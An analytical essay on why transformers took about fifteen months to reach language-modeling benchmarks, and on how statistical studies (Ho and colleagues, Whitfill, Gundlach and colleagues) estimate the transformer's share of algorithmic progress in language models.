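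Some of the later adoption was a matter of convention. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) looks at papers that study neural networks from a linguist's point of view. Twelve of the 13 papers in an earlier group analyzed LSTMs. All nine from the 2020 conferences analyzed transformers, and none discussed the reason for choosing them. Wide adoption is therefore weak evidence of how much better an architecture is.

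### Why language modeling waited

Three-quarters of WMT systems already used transformers when the language-modeling benchmarks were just getting their first transformer entries. Many of the WMT teams were university groups with modest budgets. Explanations that apply equally to translation, such as the difficulty of training transformers, can account for only part of the delay in language modeling.

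The published transformer was a translation model rather than a language model. It had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation, but a language model has no source sentence. Removing the encoder and the decoder layers that read from it leaves a working language model, because the decoder already prevents each position from using later words.

In January 2018, Peter Liu and colleagues at Google published a decoder-only transformer that wrote the opening of a Wikipedia article from its source documents. They joined the documents and the article into one sequence and trained the decoder to predict the next token. Radford and colleagues adopted this design for GPT five months later. Removing the encoder was a small change, but it did not appear in print until seven months after the original transformer paper, and a transformer took the WikiText-103 record eight months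 after that. Even if nobody could have started before Liu and colleagues' paper, the wait for it explains less than half of the lag.

Transformers were also easy to train badly. Vaswani and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 4,000 updates and then lowered it:

rate = d^(−1/2) · min(s^(−1/2), s · 4000^(−3/2))

where s is the number of the update and d is the width of the model. At a width of 512, the rate climbs to about 0.0007 and then falls with the square root of s. The need for this warm-up comes largely from where the network applies layer normalization (LN). If x is the input to an attention or feed-forward layer F, the original and later arrangements are

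original: LN(x + F(x))
later: x + F(LN(x))

In the later arrangement, an unaltered copy of the input x passes through the whole network, which gives the training signal a direct path back to every layer. Ruibin Xiong and colleagues showed in 2020 that the original arrangement has large gradients near the output at the start of training, so a full-sized learning rate can destabilize it. On a small German–English task, leaving out the learning-rate warm-up cut the original's score from about 34 BLEU to under 9, while the later arrangement trained well without it.

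Sensitivity to training settings probably explains some failed attempts and weak early scores better than it explains a year without entries. Someone used to LSTMs could have tried a transformer with a constant learning rate and concluded that it did not work, but the 2017 paper gave the warm-up schedule, and the WMT teams evidently managed to use it.

Memory was a bigger problem for long text than for single sentences. Take a transformer with 16 layers and eight attention heads in each. At four bytes per number, its attention weights for a 512-word block occupy

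16 × 8 × 512² × 4 bytes ≈ 134 megabytes

and training has to keep them for the backward pass. For a 3,600-word article, the average length in WikiText-103, they occupy 6.6 gigabytes. The GPUs that Vaswani and colleagues used had 16 gigabytes, which also had to hold the model and everything else. Liu and colleagues' plain decoder ran out of memory beyond about 4,000 tokens.

Memory limits also affected translation. Bojar and colleagues report that a team from Karlsruhe at WMT 2018 recalculated intermediate results instead of storing them, which let a model four times as large fit on one GPU and raised its score by 1.2 BLEU. In language modeling, however, Baevski and Auli set the WikiText-103 record with blocks of at most 512 words. Memory limits made early transformers worse on long text but did not prevent their use on the benchmarks.

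Hardware does not explain why the largest groups waited until late 2018. RWTH Aachen trained its large WMT 2018 transformers on four GPUs for about eight days, or roughly 770 GPU-hours, and the first transformer record on WikiText-103 took 240 GPU-hours. The first transformer record on One Billion Word took 4,600 GPU-hours, which limited the groups that could compete for it, but Google had used about 16,000 GPU-hours on slower GPUs to train its large LSTM for the same benchmark in 2016.

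Software may have mattered more. Google released Tensor2Tensor, the code behind the transformer paper, in the same month as the paper. Sockeye, Amazon's translation toolkit, included a transformer by December 2017, Marian by April 2018, and Facebook's fairseq by June 2018. In the 2019 poll, Barrault and colleagues found that Marian accounted for more than 30% of responses, fairseq for 18%, and Tensor2Tensor for 14%. Most translation groups seem to have adopted the transformer when their preferred toolkit added it.

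These were mainly translation toolkits, and most people who knew how to train transformers worked on translation. Michael Auli had worked on ConvS2S before he and Baevski used fairseq to set the first transformer records on WikiText-103 and One Billion Word. The most likely explanation for the long lag is that few people with this experience had turned to the older language-modeling benchmarks before 2018. This explanation is hard to test because nobody recorded the experiments that researchers chose not to run.

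A fifteen-month delay is short by historical standards. Gundersen writes in *A History of Large Language Models* that the 2003 neural language model that Sun and Iyyer later modernized took roughly a decade to have its full impact, because neural networks were hard to train at the time. As late as 2012, researchers complained that such models took weeks to train even on moderately sized datasets, and most practitioners still used n-grams. The transformer spread quickly, in part because it trained faster than the models it replaced.

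### Gains from attention before and after 2017

Some of the transformer's ideas had improved benchmark scores before it was published in June 2017. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention for translation in September 2014. The following year, a basic form of attention added 2.8 BLEU to a recurrent English–German system. That gain was larger than the big transformer's later lead of 2.4 BLEU over the best earlier single model.

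Self-attention is older than the transformer. In January 2016, Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata let an LSTM attend to its own earlier states as it read. Their network reached a perplexity of 108 on Penn Treebank, compared with 115 for an ordinary LSTM in the same study. Both were far worse than the 2014 record of 78.4, so the improvement does not appear in the series of record scores. That June, Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google compared pairs of sentences using attention without recurrence. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, later co-wrote the transformer paper.

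In December 2016, the continuous cache, which looks up similar earlier states, lowered an LSTM's loss on WikiText-103 by 0.18 nats. That is about 40% of the first transformer's gain over the best recurrent model, although the cache started from a much weaker baseline.

Recurrent models also borrowed from the transformer. RNMT+, Edinburgh's recurrent systems at WMT 2018 and the Relational Memory Core all used multi-head attention. The Relational Memory Core was the best recurrent model with fixed weights on WikiText-103 when the first transformer result appeared there. It was 0.04 nats ahead of the QRNN, so using the QRNN as the baseline would increase the transformer's jump from 0.43 to 0.48 nats.

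The right baseline depends on the question. A researcher comparing self-attention with recurrence should use the strongest recurrent model available, including any improvements it borrowed from the transformer. A researcher measuring the effect of the transformer's publication should instead credit those improvements to the transformer. Because they appeared in benchmark results before the full architecture did, counting them this way spreads the transformer's influence over more months and makes the final jump smaller.

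### Smooth averages and jumping records

Slow adoption smooths the average score on a benchmark much more than the record. Suppose groups publish 20 language models a month on one benchmark, and the share that are transformers follows an S-curve,

a(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − 18)/3))

where t is the number of months since the transformer's publication. The share passes half at month 18. One model in ten is well tuned. A well-tuned recurrent model has a loss of 3.35 nats and any other recurrent model 3.85, while transformers have losses of 2.95 and 3.45. Neither architecture improves over time, so only adoption changes.

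The average loss is then 3.80 − 0.40 · a(t). The record stays at 3.35 until the first well-tuned transformer appears, because a poorly tuned one is worse than the best recurrent model. With 20 models a month, the expected number of well-tuned transformers reaches one in month 13.

| Month | Transformer share | Average loss | Record loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 3.80 | 3.35 |
| 6 | 2% | 3.79 | 3.35 |
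| 12 | 12% | 3.75 | 3.35 |
| 13 | 16% | 3.74 | 2.95 |
| 18 | 50% | 3.60 | 2.95 |
| 24 | 88% | 3.45 | 2.95 |
| 36 | Almost 100% | 3.40 | 2.95 |

The average loss never falls by more than about 0.03 nats in a month, but the record falls by 0.40 nats at once, while five out of six new models are still recurrent. On a less popular benchmark that gets five new models a month, the same jump would come around month 18. Slower adoption also delays the jump but doesn't make it smaller.

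A real adoption curve can look just as smooth. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) counts papers at major NLP conferences that mention at least one language model from a fixed list. The share rose from 35% in mid-2020 to 84% at the end of 2023, with no increase of more than ten percentage points between consecutive conferences. An analyst with only this series would see no sudden breakthrough, though it tracks mentions of models, not architectures or scores.

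Models of every kind improve between an architecture's publication and its adoption, so the delay can change the size of a jump. On WikiText-103, the best perplexity with fixed weights fell from 37.2 in June 2017, set by a convolutional network, to 31.6 in June 2018, set by a recurrent one. Baevski and Auli's transformer improved on the 2018 record by 0.43 nats. Its gain over the 2017 record would have been 0.60 nats, but a transformer from 2017 would have lacked its adaptive input embeddings. With ordinary shared word tables, the same network scored 23.4, which would have been a gain of 0.46 nats over the 2017 record. On these figures, the 15-month delay barely changed the size of the jump.

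A delay can still mislead an analyst who assumes that any break must fall in June 2017. For example, a flat record might improve by 0.40 nats in a single jump 15 months after that date. A straight line fitted to monthly readings over the two years from June 2017 would start 0.12 nats worse than the old level and improve by 0.28 nats a year. The analyst would then report a slope change with a small initial setback instead of the jump.

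The delay in adoption can therefore explain why the records broke on different dates, and why a chart of average scores or a fit with the wrong break date shows gradual change. It cannot explain why the gain on One Billion Word was small even after a competitive transformer arrived, or the tie on Penn Treebank in January 2019. WMT 2014 had no delay, yet the transformer was less than a month ahead of the English–German trend for single models.

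## Statistical tests for a break across many models

Each benchmark has only a few records from before and after the transformer's arrival. One way to get more data is to fit a single statistical model to many published systems, including those that never held a record. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at MIT and the research group Epoch, does this for WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank.

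Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models from around 200 papers and their own evaluations. About 231 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023, had the details the analysis needed. The main analysis keeps at most three models from each paper so a few large studies don't dominate it. It also leaves out models that use a cache or were found by automated architecture search, which should exclude the NAS cell, a former record holder on Penn Treebank.

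### A scaling law with a date in it

The analysis starts from a scaling law in which loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, N, and the amount of training text, D. Ho and colleagues add the publication date, Y:

L = A · N^(−α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + B · D^(−β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year. A and B differ by benchmark, while all models share the exponents α and β and the yearly rates a and b. The main version has no irreducible floor, because it could not be estimated precisely from the data.

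Under this law, a model published a year later performs as if it had e^(a/α) times as many parameters and e^(b/β) times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at a yearly rate of

a/α + b/β ≈ 0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040 ≈ 0.96

which means that it doubles about every 8.7 months. Refitting the law to resampled data gives a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. In other words, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. Neither a nor b is statistically distinguishable from zero, because resamples with a high value of one tend to have a low value of the other. Only their combined effect is reasonably clear.

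The result also depends on what counts as training text. The main version counts a corpus once, however many times a model trains on it, so the 180 passes through WikiText-103 by Baevski and Auli's model count the same as the QRNN's 14. Counting every pass, and dropping about 90 models whose number of passes is unknown, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, with an interval from 1.4 to 20.9 months. Keeping those models and assuming one pass for each gives 9.1 months.

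A simpler method would be to pick a level of performance and track how much compute models need to reach it, but the result depends heavily on the level. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 0.7 months at 88%. Ho and colleagues tried this method on language models and got halving times of 14.9 months for matching Megatron-LM and 5.9 months for matching GPT-2.

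The scaling law does not require choosing a threshold, but it assumes that efficiency grows exponentially at a constant rate. The eight-month trend is smooth partly because of this assumption, so detecting breaks requires a separate test.

### Before and after a chosen year

For that test, Ho and colleagues added a dummy variable that is 0 for models published before the start of a chosen year and 1 for later ones, which gives each group its own doubling time. They ran the test for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was markedly faster after the 2017 cutoff but only slightly faster after the other four, and they concluded that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speedup.

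The break at the start of 2017 is too early to mark the transformer's arrival. It comes more than five months before the transformer paper, and the earliest decoder-only transformer in the dataset, Baevski and Auli's, is from September 2018. The later group therefore begins with 20 months of older architectures. During those months, the retuned LSTM, AWD-LSTM and the mixture of softmaxes together lowered the WikiText-2 record from 87.7 to 61.5. Better regularization and tuning of LSTMs could produce a break at the start of 2017 without the transformer.

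If the transformer had greatly increased the pace of progress, the 2018 cutoff should also have shown a clear difference, but it shows at most a slight increase. The dummy tests for a change in slope, so a one-time jump in late 2018 could still distort the result by making the later group's progress look faster. But that jump would fall in the later group with either cutoff, so it does not easily explain why only the 2017 cutoff shows a clear difference.

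There are also few models from before 2017, so the earlier group's doubling time is uncertain. Trying five cutoffs instead of one makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance.

The lack of a break at the other cutoffs is also weak evidence. The interval for a single doubling time, estimated from all the data, runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If the true doubling time had fallen from 12 months to 6, both values would fit inside that interval. Estimates from each half of the data are even less precise. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the test has too little power to rule out smaller changes.

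### The transformer term

A separate calculation in the same paper looks for a level jump and ties it to the architecture instead of the date. That makes it better suited to an architecture that took 15 months to reach WikiText-103. The calculation multiplies the predicted loss of every transformer by a constant,

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ))

which is always between 0 and 1. With 103 transformers and 127 other models, the fit puts the transformer's loss 4.6% lower than that of an otherwise similar model, with an interval from 3.0% to 7.0%. The paper calls this reducible loss, but with no floor in the main version, it is simply the loss.

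The best recurrent model on WikiText-103 before the transformer had a perplexity of 31.6. Reducing its loss by 4.6% would lower the perplexity to about 27, a gain of 0.16 nats. The first transformer gained 0.43 nats, so under the fitted law, most of that gain must come from the transformer's size, its later date, or ordinary variation between models.

Sun and Iyyer's controlled experiment offers a rough check on Ho and colleagues' interval. At equal size, their transformer had a test loss 6.6% lower than their modernized feed-forward network, which performed about as well as the QRNN. That difference is near the top of the interval.

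Ho and colleagues express the 4.6% as a compute-equivalent gain by calculating how far a transformer's parameters and training text could shrink before its predicted loss matched that of another architecture. At a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, the transformer saves a factor of 7.2 in compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. If efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, a 7.2-fold gain takes 24 months, so the paper describes the transformer as nearly two years of progress. The ends of the interval correspond to 14 months and almost four years. These figures measure efficiency gains at fixed compute, so they are not comparable with the years-ahead figures for benchmark records, which also include the effects of larger compute budgets.

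The 7.2-fold figure is more fragile than the 4.6% behind it. With the paper's fitted exponents, loss falls very slowly as compute grows, roughly as compute to the power −0.02. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about −0.048 for transformers, and at that rate a 4.6% reduction is worth only 2.7 times as much compute. (A different exponent would also change the estimate of 4.6%, so this only illustrates the sensitivity.)

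The term also applies the same percentage to all three benchmarks. The record shows a large gain on WikiText-103 and a tie on Penn Treebank, so the 4.6% figure is an average of quite different cases.

Changes in testing could also distort the result. Ho and colleagues note that switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered one LSTM's perplexity by about 30%, or 0.36 nats. That is more than twice the transformer effect calculated above, and the switch became common around the time of GPT. Context length, which the analysis does not control for, could have the opposite effect, because tests with short contexts would understate the transformer's advantage.

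To check whether older architectures were improving as fast, Ho and colleagues removed the transformers and fitted the trend again. They got a doubling time of 8.8 months, almost the same as before, but its interval runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative doubling time means that models were becoming less efficient, so the result provides almost no evidence for or against steady progress.

### Crediting parameters or architecture

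The paper also uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit, to divide the improvement from one model to another into four parts. The calculation changes one factor at a time from its old value to its new one, in every possible order, and averages each factor's contribution to the fall in predicted perplexity.

| Change | More parameters | More text | Better use of parameters | Better use of text |
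|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| 2016 LSTM to 2018 transformer | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-2 (2019) | 48.7% | 46.3% | 0.6% | 4.3% |

The 79.3% in the middle row comes from the main scaling law, which does not distinguish between architectures, so it does not show that size mattered far more than architecture. The two columns for better use depend only on the time between the models, so an LSTM with the transformer's size and date would get the same split. This also helps explain why those columns shrink so much in the last row, which covers only about five months.

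The law also assumes that extra parameters help an LSTM as much as a transformer. But on WikiText-103, Baevski and Auli's transformer did far better than Rae and colleagues' LSTM, even though the LSTM had more than twice as many parameters.

If the transformer made large models worth training, some of the 79.3% should be credited to the architecture. Ho and colleagues note that their 7.2-fold estimate could be too low if the transformer was a convenient way to use more compute. They cannot settle the question with their data, because the law attributes all of the gain from a larger model to its size, regardless of what made that size useful.

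### Better methods and bigger budgets

Newer models usually had both better methods and more compute, which makes the two hard to separate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds a less obvious problem. Some groups have better methods than others in the same year, and they may choose their budgets accordingly. In a simplified version of the scaling law with only training text,

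ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε

where ε is the quality of a group's methods compared with the trend for that year. The regression cannot observe ε. If groups with better methods also use more text, the regression mistakes some of their skill for the benefit of text and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better methods let a group manage with less text, the benefit of text looks too small and the estimate of progress is too high.

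Whitfill suspects the latter, because Ho and colleagues' exponent for text is about 0.04, while experiments that hold the methods fixed give about 0.37. Ho and colleagues divide by this exponent to estimate progress, so their estimate could, to a first approximation, be nine times too high. A ninefold correction would lengthen the doubling time from 8.4 months to more than six years. By Whitfill's formulas, this kind of selection would also inflate the yearly rate b, making the error larger.

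Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One, according to Ho and colleagues, is that about 80% of their models with known compute fall in a range where scaling laws with quite different exponents predict similar slopes. The ninefold figure is best read as a sign of how large the error could be, not as a corrected estimate.

In simulations using the real dates and dataset sizes, Whitfill set true progress at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between method quality and the amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much groups are assumed to differ.

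The transformer term has a similar weakness. Many of the early transformer language models came from Google, Facebook and OpenAI, so the 4.6% may partly reflect the skill of those groups. Whitfill's preferred remedy, experiments that deliberately vary the compute or the algorithm, also avoids this problem.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

A different objection comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. If that pattern holds, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older algorithm is chosen for comparison.

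Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern transformers that use a mixture of experts and train on exponentially growing compute. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs. But the same series is always twice as efficient as dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every word, so its growth rate relative to them is zero. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites evidence that the advantage of a mixture of experts also grows with compute, which would make the second rate greater than zero but still different from the first.

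The choice of reference model changes estimates of how much of the improvement in benchmark scores came from compute and how much from algorithms, though it doesn't change the scores themselves. Compared with LSTMs, the transformer looks like a lasting increase in the rate of algorithmic progress, but when an early transformer is the reference, the same history looks like one jump followed by modest refinements.

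*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post on LessWrong, uses this argument to call the eight-month halving time mostly an artifact. In its hypothetical example, researchers switch to transformers in 2018 and afterwards only make them larger, without improving any algorithm. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold by 2025, Ho and colleagues' method would count that growth as continuing algorithmic progress of about 39% a year.

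A commenter was not sure that the method would make this mistake. The dataset contains many models from after 2018, of different dates and sizes, and if later ones did no better with the same compute, the regression should show no progress. The commenter also noted that the results are very noisy because date and compute are strongly correlated.

The objection would hold if the dataset contained only transformers, but the main law gives LSTMs and transformers the same exponents. If transformers benefit more from scale than those exponents allow, the law will count some of the extra benefit as progress over time, because the larger models came later. Ho and colleagues also tested versions with other kinds of exponents, including ones that change over time. These explained 88% to 91% of the variation among held-out models, compared with about 91% for the main version. The benchmark data alone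 therefore give little reason to prefer constant exponents.

### Smooth or punctuated progress

Ho and colleagues attribute about 20% of nine years of efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% to it at 2023 compute levels, and 88% to the transformer and Chinchilla's correction of Kaplan's scaling advice together. They conclude that progress is less steady than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture.

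Their 72% is a share of the 3,360-fold gain they could reconstruct. Their estimate for the transformer would still be a 59% share of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold total. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the two papers' different estimates of the transformer's gain, 7.2-fold and 352-fold.

The concentration may also partly reflect which improvements the experiments covered. A commenter on the LessWrong post listed 15 techniques from recent models that the experiments had left out. A member of Gundlach's team replied that both papers cover only 2012 to 2023 and that many of those techniques came later. The post includes a guess that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to no more than about tenfold.

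If an architecture's advantage grows with compute, and compute grows steadily, a single invention will produce steady efficiency gains for years. This could explain why the test finds no clear break at the 2018 cutoff, even if the transformer caused much of the later improvement. A simpler explanation is that the test has low power, and the data are consistent with both.

Forethought recalculated the trend with compute held fixed, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold if compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to 13. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers.

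*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes further and says Gundlach and colleagues "conclusively" showed that the standard model is wrong. That model treats capability as A × T, the level of algorithms multiplied by training compute. The paper offers an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms stop helping once A exceeds T. "Conclusively" is too strong for evidence from one LSTM design with at most 20.5 million parameters, but the result is a good reason not to assume an algorithm's advantage is the same at every scale.

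### Replies and new estimates

Ho responded to both criticisms in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He conceded that his paper had implicitly assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, an assumption he called clearly false, and described Whitfill's argument as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He also found it plausible that much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few innovations. His main doubt about Gundlach and colleagues' work was that it extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

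Ho now thinks better training data explains much of the apparent algorithmic progress. Around the time of the transformer's arrival, better data could explain some of the gains from GPT-2 and later models that trained on outside text, but it cannot explain gains among models that trained only on WikiText-103 or Penn Treebank, since their training text did not change.

His current best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. This estimate includes training after the initial language-modeling stage, so it does not revise the eight-month figure. The error bars on the pre-training estimates he reviewed range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

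Other recent estimates vary just as widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities falls. It estimates a 60-fold fall per year by one calculation and a 16-fold fall from the median trend. A commenter on the LessWrong version argued that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have been trained with large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

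*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many benchmarks into one capability scale. Its direct estimates of the yearly gain at a fixed compute budget range from 0.1 to 1.6 units on that scale. The paper had too few starting models at widely different budgets to test whether algorithmic progress depends on compute scale, so it cannot resolve the disagreement between Ho and Gundlach.
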